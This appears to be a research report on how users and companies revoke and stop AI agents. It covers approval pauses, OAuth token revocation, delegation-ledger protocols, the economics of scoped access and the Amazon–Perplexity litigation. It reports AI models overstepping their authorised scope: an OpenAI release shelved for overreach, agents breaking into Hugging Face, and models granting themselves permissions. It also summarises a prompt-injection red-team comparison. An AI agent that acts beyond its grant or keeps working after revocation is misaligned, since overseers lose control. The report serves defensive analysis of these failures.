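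Refusing an approval prompt can also come too late. Five of the six frameworks can ask for approval before an action, but in all five, the pause did not stop other actions that the agent had started in the same step. In 1,000 randomly generated LangGraph workflows, all 577 of these parallel actions took effect during the pause, but none of the 694 actions due in later steps did. When Khan tested the frameworks with real models, actions took effect during the pause in 215 of 1,200 runs. Those tasks were designed to make this possible, though, and in more natural customer-service tasks the models made their changes one at a time.

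The small programs show that these failures can happen, but not how often they do. Khan's remedy is a gate outside the framework that blocks any action from a cancelled run. It prevented every failure Khan had measured, provided no action could bypass it.

### What revoking a token does

*OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) sets out the standard procedure. The client sends a token to the authorisation server, which invalidates it immediately, although the change may take a while to reach other servers.

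The effect of a revocation request depends on which token the client sends. If the client sends the refresh token, a server that can revoke access tokens should also invalidate those issued under the same grant. If the client sends an access token, the server may leave the refresh token working. So if software revokes only the assistant's access token, the assistant could immediately use the refresh token to get a new one.

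The server's success response is also weak evidence, because the server gives the same response when the token is already invalid. A program that sends the wrong string by mistake could therefore report that it had revoked the assistant's access.

API Evangelist (2026), a blog about software interfaces, points out that when a service checks signed tokens by itself, revoking a token means getting the service newer information than the token contains. Even then, the service refuses only new requests and may finish a job it has already accepted without checking the token again.

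### A booking that goes ahead anyway

Zhu and Wang describe a case in which an agent appears to have stopped but its work continues. Suppose the employee plans to present her report to Alice at a hired venue. At three o'clock, the assistant places a provisional hold on a room and queues a message asking another company's booking agent to confirm it at five. At four, Alice calls off the meeting. The employee cancels the task, receives an acknowledgement, revokes the assistant's token, and sees the assistant's process end. At five, the booking agent reads the message and confirms the room with its own credential, and the venue charges the employee's firm.

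The software correctly told her that the assistant had stopped and its token no longer worked, but by then neither the hold nor the message depended on the assistant or its token.

When a user revokes her assistant's access, the revocation has to end the use of her grant everywhere, including by agents the assistant gave work to, and leave other people's grants intact. Suppose the assistant asked a booking agent to reserve a room for her, and a colleague separately authorised the same agent to reserve rooms for his clients. Shutting down the agent would also stop his bookings, which never depended on her permission. But if the agent were left alone, it could still confirm her room, perhaps with his permission as the justification.

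### Retiring one grant at every service

Zhu and Wang propose a protocol for this:

1. **Retire the grant.** A central ledger marks the current version of the employee's grant as retired. In the same step, it fixes a list of every service that could act under the grant and a list of the messages already on their way between services.
2. **Stop new authority under it.** Nobody can now use the retired version to issue, delegate or widen a permission. Permissions that agents already hold still work at this point.
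3. **Place a barrier at every service that can still act.** Each service records the barrier in its own log and refuses any later action under the retired grant. It must provide a receipt for each outstanding action that it accepted before the barrier.
4. **Account for work in transit.** For each message, the services must show that the recipient accepted it, that a barrier refused it, or that it expired.
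5. **Return a verdict.** The answer is "stopped", "not stopped" or "cannot tell".

In the employee's case, the venue's barrier would refuse the confirmation at five o'clock, even though the booking agent's own credential was still valid. This works only if the booking agent's request includes a record of whose grant it relies on.

Messages need separate treatment because two services can both truthfully report that they have no outstanding work while a message is travelling between them. The protocol therefore compares three lists and requires

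S = T = R

where T is the list of messages fixed in the first step, S the messages that senders recorded, and R the messages with a recorded outcome. It matches individual identifiers, since with a simple count, one lost message and one duplicate would cancel out.

The verdict is "stopped" only if every service has supplied complete evidence. Proof that something is still active makes it "not stopped", even if other evidence is missing. In all other cases, the verdict is "cannot tell", and waiting longer does not change that. A "stopped" verdict applies to one grant and doesn't mean that earlier actions have been undone. If the venue had confirmed the room before its barrier was in place, the employee would still have to cancel the booking.

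The protocol also handles work the employee shares with a colleague. If either person's grant would be enough for a particular booking, the record lists the two grants as alternatives. When the employee withdraws hers, the booking can continue only if the system switches it to her colleague's current grant in a single step, for the same operation and nothing wider. If the company requires both grants, the record lists them only as a pair, and her withdrawal leaves the booking without authority.

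### How Zhu and Wang tested the protocol

Zhu and Wang built a working version and ran it on 17 cases, all of which gave the expected outcome. Five of the cases isolate what it takes to stop an action that a worker program scheduled before anyone intervened. In each, the program acknowledged a cancellation and then attempted the action.

| Intervention | Cases | Late action |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellation only | 2 | Accepted in both |
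| Cancellation, and grant retired | 1 | Accepted |
| Cancellation, grant retired, and barrier in place | 2 | Refused in both |

The barrier also held in one case where the system restarted and in another where a program was using out-of-date information. A separately written checker agreed with all 17 outcomes. It then rejected all 44 records that Zhu and Wang had deliberately corrupted, even though they had recalculated the digital fingerprints so that the changes would not be obvious.

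These results show that the software behaves as its designers intended. The tests used simulated services and harmless records in place of real actions, and Zhu and Wang did not run the protocol on any commercial service. A company using the protocol would need every service on its list to install barriers and report outstanding work, and a service missing from the list could act unnoticed.

### Revocation along a chain of delegation

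Someone also has to work out which agents lose their authority when one delegation ends. Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, represent delegations as a network of arrows that starts from trusted sources of authority, such as the employee and her colleague. If someone withdraws delegation e, the agents that should lose authority are

T(e) = reach(G) \ reach(G \ {e})

where G is the whole network, reach(G) is the set of agents that a chain of delegations connects to a source, and the backslash means "without". In other words, an agent loses its authority only if every chain leading to it used the withdrawn delegation. The booking agent would keep its authority because her colleague's chain still reaches it. A catering agent that only her assistant had engaged would lose it.

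Liu and colleagues compared this rule with two simpler ones. The first cuts off the agent at the end of the withdrawn delegation and everything below it. The second does the same but stops at the boundary of the organisation that issues the revocation, so it can miss agents run by other companies. They replayed 1,960 withdrawals in workflows built with LangGraph:

| Type of withdrawal | Cases | Simpler rule | VERA |
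|---|---|---|---|
| The agent had another source of authority | 320 | Cutting off everything below revoked the agent in all 320 | Kept the agent in all 320 |
| The loss of authority crossed an organisational boundary | 880 | Stopping at the boundary missed agents in all 880 | Correct in all 880 |

These perfect scores follow almost directly from the rules, so they mainly confirm that the software works. How often agents share helpers is more informative. In 13 of the 25 combinations of workflow and input, at least one agent had more than one source of authority. But the researchers set up those workflows themselves, so real companies' agents may share less or more.

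Withdrawals can also interact. If the employee and her colleague both withdraw their permission, the booking agent should lose all its authority. But a system that checks each withdrawal separately, as if the other person's permission still stood, will revoke nothing. In randomly generated networks, this error left agents wrongly authorised in about 21% of the combinations that Liu and colleagues tested. Administrators are most likely to encounter this error during a security incident, when they withdraw many permissions at once.

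VERA assumes that any one source of authority is enough, so it would need a different rule for actions that require two people's approval. It determines who should lose authority, but doesn't deliver that decision to the services or deal with messages already in a queue.

### Signals that end live sessions

Lodderstedt and colleagues noted in 2013 that there was no standard way for an authorisation server to notify other services of a revocation. The Continuous Access Evaluation Profile, which Shajari's design draws on, helps to fill this gap. For example, if the employee's company disables her account, its identity system can send the services she uses a signal to end her live sessions.

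Liu and colleagues suggest a way to estimate how much an agent can do after a revocation. If it makes v requests a second, services rely on a saved permission for L seconds, and news of the revocation takes δ seconds to arrive, the agent may complete up to

v(L + δ)

further requests. With one request a second, a five-minute permission and a ten-second delay, that is 310. If the signal makes services discard the saved permission as soon as it arrives, only the delay counts, and the number falls to 10.

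*Global Token Revocation* (Parecki, 2026) proposes a broader command that would let a company's identity system or security software instruct an authorisation server to revoke all of a user's tokens and make her sign in again. This would suit a stolen account, but using it against one misbehaving agent could also stop every other agent working for the same employee. The February version was a draft, not an adopted standard, and was due to lapse on 29 August.

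It is unclear how many agent products respond to signals like these. The Model Context Protocol's cancellation rules don't cover such signals, because the rules apply to individual requests and not to a user's whole session. In Michael and Roesner's tests, Claude Cowork gave users no way to withdraw an old session's folder access. A company that relies on quick revocation should test each product by withdrawing access during a live session and checking whether the next request fails.

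### Which agents a company can stop

How quickly a company can stop an agent depends mostly on where its work has gone:

| The agent's situation | When it stops |
|---|---|
| It works in a sandbox on one machine, with no network access | When the operating system ends the agent and every program it started |
| It reaches services only through an intermediary that checks each request | At its next request |
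| It uses signed tokens that services check by themselves | When the access token expires, if the refresh token no longer works |
| It has queued messages, scheduled jobs or delegated work | When each service involved has cancelled or blocked that work |
| It has given work to a service that reports nothing | Nobody can tell |

With current tools, a company can promptly stop an agent that runs in a sandbox or behind an intermediary, provided no other service has already accepted work from it. If the agent uses signed tokens, the company can at least limit the delay before it stops. Once an agent has spread its work across several companies, someone has to track down each piece, and no widely used standard automates this.

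The employee should normally cancel the assistant's outstanding tasks before revoking its token. A service that requires authorisation also requires a valid token to cancel a task, so if she revokes the assistant's only token first, the assistant can no longer cancel its tasks. If an attacker may be controlling the assistant, it is safer to revoke the token at once and ask the services to cancel the tasks.

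If the company running the booking agent won't reveal what is in its queue, refuse jobs on request or guarantee that old ones expire, the employee can't tell at four o'clock whether the queue is empty or contains the message due at five. Everything the employee can observe is the same in both cases, so any method that reports the agent as stopped when the queue is empty will also report it as stopped when the message is still waiting. Zhu and Wang show that no protocol can avoid this error, because the information needed to distinguish the two cases never leaves the service.

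A user who revokes an agent's permission may still be able to rule out particular harms from work already queued. For example, if a venue blocks the agent's booking, the room stays unbooked even if the request is still in the queue. Otherwise, the best protection is to decide before granting access which services may receive delayed work, and to choose services that can list that work, refuse it or let it expire.

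## How companies compete over agent permissions

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI competed over how long their coding agents could work without stopping for approval, and each presented its replacement for approval prompts as safer. Outside coding, the competition has been more hostile. An agent that shops for its user needs access to stores that may want to keep it out.

### Product moves in 2026

Anthropic released auto mode in March as a research preview for its Team plan, describing it as a middle path between approving every step and skipping all permission checks. OpenAI followed with Auto-review in April. Trębacz and colleagues wrote that most of OpenAI's internal use of the Codex desktop app, measured in tokens, was in Auto-review mode by the end of that month.

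On 7 August, Anthropic announced that new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode from 14 August. Hall (2026), in *PSA*, confirmed that day that the change had begun. Anthropic also stopped charging subscribers on these plans and its Ultra plan for the extra tokens the reviewer uses. In March it had warned that auto mode might slightly increase costs, which gave users a small reason to leave it off. Anthropic benefits too, because it promotes long unattended runs as a use for newer models such as Claude Opus 5.

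Customers who used Claude Code through an Enterprise plan, the API or a cloud provider still had to opt in, to give their administrators time to review the change. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default the following week in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans. It promised to email Enterprise administrators before the change reached them. The safety figures it had published in August cover only Claude Code, so they do not show how well auto mode works in the other apps.

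OpenAI made similar changes to Codex. Vaughan's *Codex CLI v0.147.0* (2026) reports that on 7 August OpenAI added a command-line option, `--approve-for-me`, that lets users turn on Auto-review without editing a settings file. The same release stopped Codex from using credentials in repositories the user had not marked as trusted. On 20 August, OpenAI retired a policy that prompted before every command that changed something, even if the sandbox already restricted it. Vaughan's *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* (2026) explains that security teams had used this policy as a second layer of protection.

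OpenAI kept human approval for purchases. Its *Release notes* (2026) introduced ChatGPT Wallet on 13 November. Before the agent pays, the user reviews the merchant, items, total and card, then authorises the purchase with her face or fingerprint. The agent receives a substitute payment credential instead of the card number. This design resembles Agent Step-Up and suggests that OpenAI considers some approval prompts worth keeping.

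### A release that scope held back

Reuters reported in September, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved the public release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope.

OpenAI held the model back even though a sandbox or reviewer can block some of what such a model attempts. The company was under unusual pressure at the time because its agents had broken into Hugging Face only two months earlier, so the decision may not mean that developers now routinely require models to stay within scope before release. But it does show that overreach can prevent a product launch, whether or not customers are asking for narrower access.

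### The Trajectory Labs comparison

Anthropic's August announcement directly compared Claude Code with its rival, Codex. Anthropic had commissioned Trajectory Labs, an outside testing company, to run 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each on both products. Outside the test, a successful attack would have caused irreversible harm, such as fraud or the theft of sensitive data.

| Model and permission mode | Successful attacks | Implied count |
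|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, auto mode | 0% | 0 of 720 for each model |
| Anthropic's latest models, permission checks bypassed | 0.09% on average | 2 of 2,160 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Auto-review | 5.83% | 42 of 720 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Full Access | 19.03% | 137 of 720 |

The percentages are Anthropic's. The counts follow from them, if the 0.09% average covers the same three Claude models.

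Trajectory Labs tested both products with the same scenarios and browser tools, which it had built. It used the latest public versions as of 17 July and did not share the scenarios with Anthropic. It had optimised the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, so they were new to every model in the table. GPT-5.6 Sol ran at its maximum reasoning setting, while the Claude models ran on "high".

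The test left out the safeguards each company builds into its browser extension, so Anthropic says the results measure the underlying models rather than everything that would protect a user in practice. Anthropic also does not report how often either reviewer blocked legitimate work in these scenarios.

Auto-review cut successful attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol by 69%. The test could barely measure the effect of auto mode's reviewer, because only about two of 2,160 attacks succeeded without it. The Claude models with no reviewer resisted these attacks better than GPT-5.6 Sol did with one. Most of Anthropic's advantage therefore came from its models or the rest of its agent software, although the heading above the results in its announcement credits auto mode.

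Testing each model with the other company's reviewer would help separate the two effects. This should be feasible, since the Singapore Management University researchers who built Caper ran Claude Code with other developers' models.

The ten runs of each scenario are also not independent. The 42 successes against Auto-review could have come from as few as five scenarios or as many as 42. If the 72 scenarios are a random sample of attacks of this kind, and p is the share of such attacks that would succeed at least once in ten tries, the chance that none of the 72 succeeds is (1 − p)⁷². That chance is 5% when p is about 4%, so even with a score of zero, a few in every hundred such attacks could still succeed.

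OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review the week before Anthropic published these results, as Anthropic acknowledges in a footnote to the announcement. A customer choosing between the two products now would need a new test.

### What the developers advertise

OpenAI opens its launch post for Auto-review with how rarely sessions stop for approval. In its August announcement, Anthropic puts more weight on safety and claims that auto mode matched or outperformed manual review on every measure it tested. Both companies compare their reviewers mainly with permission prompts that people tend to approve, and neither launch post includes a comparison with a sandbox that has no exceptions.

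Both companies also sell control to administrators. An administrator can set auto mode as the default for a whole organisation or turn it off. Soldani explains that this managed policy is the only Claude Code control that users cannot remove. Claude Code can also export its permission decisions and mode changes, which gives a company a record for auditors. Administrators can use these controls to extend agents' autonomy as well as restrict it. Garner Health made auto mode the default for all 550 of its employees and no longer relies on hand-written lists of permitted commands.

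Companies don't compete on revocation, at least in their launch posts. Anthropic's posts from March and August and OpenAI's from April don't give figures for how quickly an agent loses access after a user withdraws it, or how much of the agent's outstanding work then stops. A useful figure would be the longest delay between a user withdrawing access during a live session and the service first refusing the agent's request. Developers would also need to say which outstanding work their products cancel. Customers could then compare products on revocation, as they already can on interruptions.

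### Identity companies

Okta and Microsoft (through its Entra products) sell software that manages who can sign in to a company's systems and what they can reach. This software can cover agents from several developers, while Anthropic's auto mode governs only Anthropic's agents.

In its security guidance, Microsoft describes a team that gives an agent a broad "Reader" role because its first job is only to find problems. When the team later wants the agent to fix those problems, it grants more write access than the agent needs, and nobody revisits the decision. Microsoft recommends giving each agent its own permanent identity, with just-in-time access when a task needs more.

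Microsoft also tells companies to practise disabling an agent, as they would test any other feature, and to have a fast way to shut it down that "actually invalidates credentials and tokens". The guidance sets no time limit for the shutdown.

The advice to give each agent its own identity suits Microsoft's business, because it leaves customers with more identities to manage. It is still sound, because a company cannot revoke one agent's access separately if it cannot tell that agent from the others. But identity software works with roles and tokens, so, like other fixed limits, it cannot judge what a user meant. A company that wants that judgement also needs a reviewer, which it may have to buy from a different supplier.

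### When a service refuses an agent

A user's permission is not enough if the service won't accept their agent. *The Coming Fight to Define the Agentic Web* (Rinehart, 2026), an article for the American Enterprise Institute, a US think tank, describes very different policies among online stores as of February. eBay banned agents that buy on a user's behalf. Shopify allowed them if a person reviewed the purchase, and directed developers to its own checkout technology. Amazon had repeatedly updated its `robots.txt` file, which lists where automated visitors may go, to exclude AI agents. Google had taken a more cooperative approach, developing a shopping protocol with Shopify, Etsy, Wayfair, Target and Walmart.

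Amazon's dispute with the AI company Perplexity has gone furthest in court. Perplexity's Comet browser includes an assistant that can log in to a user's Amazon account and place orders. Amazon sued in November 2025. It accused Perplexity of entering customers' accounts covertly, creating security risks and ignoring requests to stop, according to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*. Perplexity replied that Amazon objected to agents because they "don't have eyeballs" for its advertising.

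Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and on a similar Californian law. It had a strong precedent in *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a case in which the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held in 2016 that a platform can revoke a third party's access even if users have willingly given that party their passwords (Mondaq). In March 2026, a district judge granted a preliminary injunction against Perplexity, but stays kept it from ever taking effect (Ballard Spahr, 2026).

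On 4 August, the Ninth Circuit overturned the injunction. The hacking law punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, and the court read that word to mean a person. It treated the assistant as a tool and the user as the one who had accessed Amazon. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains that the ruling depended on how Comet works. The user's browser sent the requests, and the court understood that Perplexity's servers never communicated directly with Amazon's. A court might therefore rule differently on an agent that runs on its developer's servers.

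The Ninth Circuit kept its decision narrow, stating that it was not creating a new legal regime for agents (McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). A footnote adds that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, asks in comments on McCarthy's article whether this leaves users open to claims from Amazon. If so, a user who lets an agent shop for her could take on a legal risk that the agent's developer avoids.

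Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, but the court left the ruling in place on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). On 21 September, Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. On 1 December, a federal judge removed parts of the amended case but allowed the claims about Comet's assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed (Eslinger, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*, 2026).

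### Security or competition

On 20 September, Amazon also began blocking Muse, a new AI assistant from Meta. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports Amazon's security objections, which are that Muse doesn't identify itself, appears to store customers' credentials and collects account data. Amazon also has a commercial objection, that agents bypass its personalised shopping pages. Before the block, Meta had said that Muse cannot see users' passwords or payment methods, which it keeps in secure storage.

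The security objections are reasonable if Amazon has its facts right. A store that cannot recognise an agent cannot apply special limits to it or easily trace a fraudulent order. Users may also have less control over an agent than its developer claims. In November, two Comet users filed a proposed class action alleging that Perplexity kept collecting the addresses of websites they visited even after they turned off tracking. CNA's *Perplexity AI's Comet browser snoops on users who shut off tracking feature* reports that Perplexity did not immediately comment, and no court has ruled on the claim.

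Amazon has its own shopping agent and earns money from advertising, so keeping out rival agents helps its business. Its public argument also goes beyond security. A spokesperson compared Muse to a food delivery app, which should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. By that reasoning, Amazon could refuse even a safe agent. But an appeals court found that barring Perplexity would limit consumer choice and hold back a new technology, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026).

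Meta wants Muse to shop on Amazon, but it has restricted other companies' chatbots on WhatsApp. Rinehart notes that the European Commission opened an antitrust investigation into those restrictions.

One way to test a service's motives for restricting outside agents is to ask what an agent would have to do to gain access. A service concerned mainly about security should be able to list its conditions and apply them to its own agent too. Shopify's requirement that a person review each purchase is a condition of this kind, although Shopify also benefits from steering developers to its own checkout.

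### Permission files

Some services would accept agents for certain tasks but have no standard way to say which. Marro, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Manifests for Web Agents*, propose a file called `agent-permissions.json`, which a website would publish at a fixed address for agents to read before they act. The file can allow or forbid clicking particular parts of a page, limit how often an agent does so, or require a person's confirmation. A venue that wanted agents to check dates freely but not to book without approval could write:

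```
{ "verb": "click_element", "selector": "#check-dates",
  "allowed": true },
{ "verb": "click_element", "selector": "#confirm-booking",
  "allowed": true,
  "modifiers": { "human_in_the_loop": true } }
```

The file can also include guidelines in ordinary language and links to interfaces designed for software. An assistant could then do only what both the employee's grant and the website's file allowed.

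Nothing forces an agent to obey the file, and the venue cannot check from the file alone whether a person confirmed the booking. Marro and colleagues accept this and point to `robots.txt`, which also depends on voluntary compliance. The major search engines follow it, while companies that want to collect as much data as possible often ignore it. Marro and colleagues expect the new file to help websites focus on blocking agents that break the rules instead of blocking all agents.

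They also expect less interest from websites that depend on advertising, since agents don't look at advertisements. They hope online stores, among others, will adopt the file, but a store like Amazon sells advertising as well as goods. Amazon had already made its wishes clear in its `robots.txt` file, and developers sent agents anyway. A permission file can therefore help when agents don't know what a website's owner wants, but it can't settle a dispute between the owner and users who want something else.

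### A right to delegate

Rinehart describes a proposal by the economists Andrey Fradkin and Alex Imas to give users a legal right to send an agent, on four conditions. The agent must work through the user's own browser and credentials, act only at the user's direction, identify itself as an agent acting for the user, and collect no more data than the transaction needs. If Amazon's account of Muse is correct, Muse doesn't identify itself and so would not qualify.

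*Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) defines a user's right to delegate to an agent more narrowly than general access to a platform. A user could authorise an agent to do what she may already do in her own account, within a set scope, and could revoke that authority. The agent would act as her representative and gain no rights of its own. The paper uses an economic model to compare platform control, user control and access that depends on certification.

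One argument against platform control is that it allows what economists call hold-up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer must spend $60,000 to make its agent work reliably at one store, and would then earn $100,000. Once the developer has spent the money, the store can threaten to block the agent unless the developer hands over half the earnings. That would leave the developer with $50,000, less than it spent. If it foresees this, it won't spend the money, and the $40,000 gain is lost.

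A right for users would remove the store's threat. But if the same agent cost the store $70,000 in fraud and support, the developer would still profit from building it, even though everyone together would be $30,000 worse off.

Zhang and Xu favour certifying agents. A platform could not refuse a certified agent merely because it was automated, but it could refuse one that did not meet standards for user authorisation, security, data use and request rates. They find a stronger case for user control where most of a service's value comes from the user's and developer's own work, and for platform control where an agent could expose other people's data, as on a social network. Their simulations illustrate this reasoning but do not estimate the gains or losses in any real dispute.

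Rinehart thinks it is too early to require platforms to admit agents, because platforms would have to redesign their systems before the standards were settled, and because agents can act in parallel, faster than any human shopper could. Certification could address the speed problem by limiting the rate of requests, but someone would still have to write the standards and check that agents met them. A platform that controlled this process could use it to exclude rivals, and developers could make the tests too easy. Zhang and Xu's standards include revocability, so certification would also require developers to show how well their agents stop when a user withdraws permission.

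## Whether buyers reward narrow access

Certification could settle what a platform must accept, but developers also need a reason to build narrowly scoped agents. The most obvious would be that business customers pay for them, and there are two views on whether they do.

One view is that buyers will pay for narrow access because they bear the losses. If an agent deletes a company's live database, the company pays for the repair, so it will ask for controls before it buys. Another view is that buyers can easily see how often an agent interrupts them, but cannot tell a narrowly scoped agent from one with broad access until something goes wrong. On this view, the more convenient product wins until disclosure, audits or liability change that.

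### Hidden quality

The second view follows the economist George Akerlof's 1970 argument about used cars. A seller knows whether a car is sound, but a buyer doesn't, so the buyer offers a price that reflects the average car. Owners of sound cars find that price too low and keep their cars. The average car on sale then gets worse, so buyers offer even less.

In an invented example, buyers value a tightly scoped agent at 100 and a loosely scoped one at 80. The tight one costs 15 to supply, because someone has to define and test its limits and handle complaints about blocked work, while the loose one costs 5.

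| What buyers can see | Margin on the tight agent | Margin on the loose agent |
|---|---|---|
| The difference, so they pay 100 or 80 | 85 | 75 |
| No difference, so they pay 90 for either | 75 | 85 |

The tight agent earns more only when buyers can tell it from the loose one. Otherwise both sell at the same price, which is 90 if half the agents on sale are tight, and the loose agent earns 10 more whatever the share of tight agents. Developers therefore switch to loose agents, the price falls to 80, and each sale creates 75 of value when it could have created 85.

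An agent with narrow access can be more profitable even if only some buyers can verify its scope. If a share v of customers can check the scope and pay accordingly, while the rest pay the same price for either kind of agent, the narrow one brings in 20v more per sale on average and costs 10 more to provide. It is therefore more profitable when v exceeds one half. A test whose results only corporate security teams read could be enough, provided those teams account for most sales.

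Agents differ from used cars in ways that support the first view. A customer can read the list of scopes an agent requests and test whether revocation works. Most customers also pay by subscription, so a developer with a bad reputation loses future sales. But customers have a much harder time telling whether those scopes exceed what the work requires, or how many dangerous actions a reviewer model misses. Bad reputations also form slowly when serious harm is rare.

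### A model of the supply chain

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a market in which companies pay for safety because accidents cost them money. One provider supplies a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. The provider first decides how much to invest in safety. Each firm then negotiates an access fee with the provider, makes its own safety investment, and decides how much to sell.

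Investment here means collecting data for safety training. A firm's cost for each unit it sells is

c = a + b/(k + n^ρ)^β

where n is the provider's investment and k the firm's own. The cost a remains however much anyone invests, and b is the extra cost of accidents when nobody invests beyond the model's baseline. The exponent ρ is below 1 because the provider's data suit the firm's work less well than its own, and β determines how quickly more data reduces accidents.

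Tsoy finds that competition generally leads the firms to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes sales from its rivals. It counts those sales as a gain, but the industry as a whole doesn't gain from them. In Tsoy's formulas, a firm's profit is more sensitive to its own costs than the industry's profit is, by a factor of

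(2 + γ(m − 2))/(2 − γ)

where m is the number of firms and γ, between 0 and 1, measures how similar their products are. With five firms and γ at 0.5, the factor is about 2.3. If β is 1, each firm then aims for about 1.5 times as much safety data as would be best for the industry.

Competition may still produce too little safety. The most profitable level of safety for an industry can be far below the best level for the public, and Tsoy's main measures leave out harm to consumers that no firm pays for. The level each firm aims for also falls as more firms enter the market, because each earns less from its investment. The provider may also invest too little, since bargaining gives it only part of the benefit. The firms would gain by jointly paying it to invest more, but each negotiates separately.

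The model supports the first view in one respect. A company that pays for its agent's mistakes has reason to limit the agent's access, even if its customers never ask about permissions. However, it is not evidence that buyers reward safer products, because demand in the model depends on price and not on safety. Firms in the model also know how much each investment will reduce their costs, which is the knowledge buyers lack in Akerlof's argument.

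Permissions also differ from training data because strict limits can make agents less successful, as they did in the benchmark by Davidovich and colleagues. In Tsoy's model, extra safety investment never reduces usefulness. The firms in the model also bear the cost of their accidents, whereas the breach at Vercel made work for its customers too. Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks, assumes that the firms are alike, and does not test the model against data from real companies.

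### What developers disclose

If business customers asked about access before buying, developers would have reason to publish answers. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) recorded what the developers of 30 widely used agents had made public by 31 December 2025. They read documentation and tried demonstrations where they could, but did not test how the agents behaved.

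| What the public information described | Agents, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| A way for the user to pause or stop the agent | 20 |
| A sandbox or virtual machine | 9 |
| Built-in limits on what the agent's tools may do | 8 |
| Detailed records of the agent's actions | 10 |
| Results on capability benchmarks | 9 |
| Results of the developer's own safety tests | 5 |
| A safety report on the agent itself, not just its model | 4 |
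| Testing by a third party | 3 |

There was no documented way to stop four autonomous agents: Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot's Breeze, IBM's watsonx and n8n's agents. On some business platforms, customers could stop an agent only by stopping every agent at once or withdrawing the whole deployment.

The Index has eight safety fields for each agent, 240 in all, and Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 of them. The share of empty fields was highest for agents sold to businesses, at 66%, compared with 60% for browser agents and 44% for chat products. This is the opposite of what we would expect if the first view were right. Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight fields.

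Business suppliers may give customers more information in private, so their buyers may know more than the public documents show. A missing entry also doesn't prove that a product lacks a control. The Index predates auto mode and Auto-review, and only four developers sent substantive corrections.

Suppliers do publish some kinds of assurance. Only five of the 30 agents had no documented compliance with any standard, and many developers cited general security standards such as SOC 2 and ISO 27001. HubSpot lists several certifications and a penetration test, but not the test's methods or results. Suppliers seem willing to obtain certificates that corporate buyers already know to ask for. These certificates mostly cover how a company protects data, so a supplier can hold them all and still sell an agent with far more access than it needs.

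The law can also require companies to disclose risks. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* reports that Anthropic warned prospective shareholders about models "granting themselves permissions they had not been given". Investors had reportedly ordered six times as many shares as were available, so the warning doesn't seem to have deterred them. But the warning described a general risk, so it would not help a customer compare agents.

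### What buyers say and what they require

In surveys, people say they want narrow access, as did most of the practitioners Salerno and colleagues questioned. Respondents give up nothing by saying this, and many users of coding agents still save broad allow rules.

Sellers of security software also describe strong demand. An article in The Hacker News promoting Token Security, which sells controls for agents, gives sensible examples, such as a finance agent that may write reports but not make payments, but it gives no sales figures. It says many organisations are still trying to find the agents they already have, and a company cannot insist on narrow access for an agent it doesn't know about.

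Anthropic gave Enterprise administrators extra time to review auto mode, which is better evidence because it was a commercial choice. The company apparently expects large customers to care who controls permissions. That suggests these customers want a say over the settings, though not necessarily narrower permissions.

Procurement rules show what a buyer will insist on. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for US federal agencies, drafted a contract clause on AI in early 2026. The clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have applied to every contract for AI capabilities. After industry objected, the GSA proposed a narrower version in June and took comments until August.

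According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), the revised clause would apply only when a language model processes government data, and would exempt models built into common commercial products. It would stop suppliers from training on that data, favour models that US companies develop and run, and require "unbiased AI principles". The summary mentions no limit on what an agent may do or how long its access may last, and no requirement for how quickly it must stop. The government asked mainly about ownership, origin and data use, which are easier to write into a contract than the right scope of access for a task.

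None of these sources gives a price difference between agents with narrow access and agents with broad access, or identifies a contract that a developer won or lost because of its agent's access. Such cases may exist, since most business contracts are private. The public evidence shows that buyers value control in principle, but not how much they will pay for it.

### Insurance terms

Insurers could charge companies less for limiting what their agents can reach. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an agent has a 2% chance each year of making a serious mistake. The mistake would cost $500,000 if the agent could reach every customer's account, but $50,000 if it could reach only one team's files. The expected losses are $10,000 and $1,000 a year, so an insurer that could verify an agent's access could charge the company with the narrower access up to $9,000 a year less.

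Many insurers have instead excluded AI from their policies. According to Bloomberg Law, a review of state filings found 2,369 generative AI exclusions for general liability policies by mid-2026. National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave* describes standard wording that removes cover for injury and property damage arising from generative AI. An exclusion like this does not reward narrow access, because it applies equally to an agent that can read one folder and an agent with administrator rights. Saini (2026) reports in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* that the head of the insurance broker Marsh wants a more nuanced approach.

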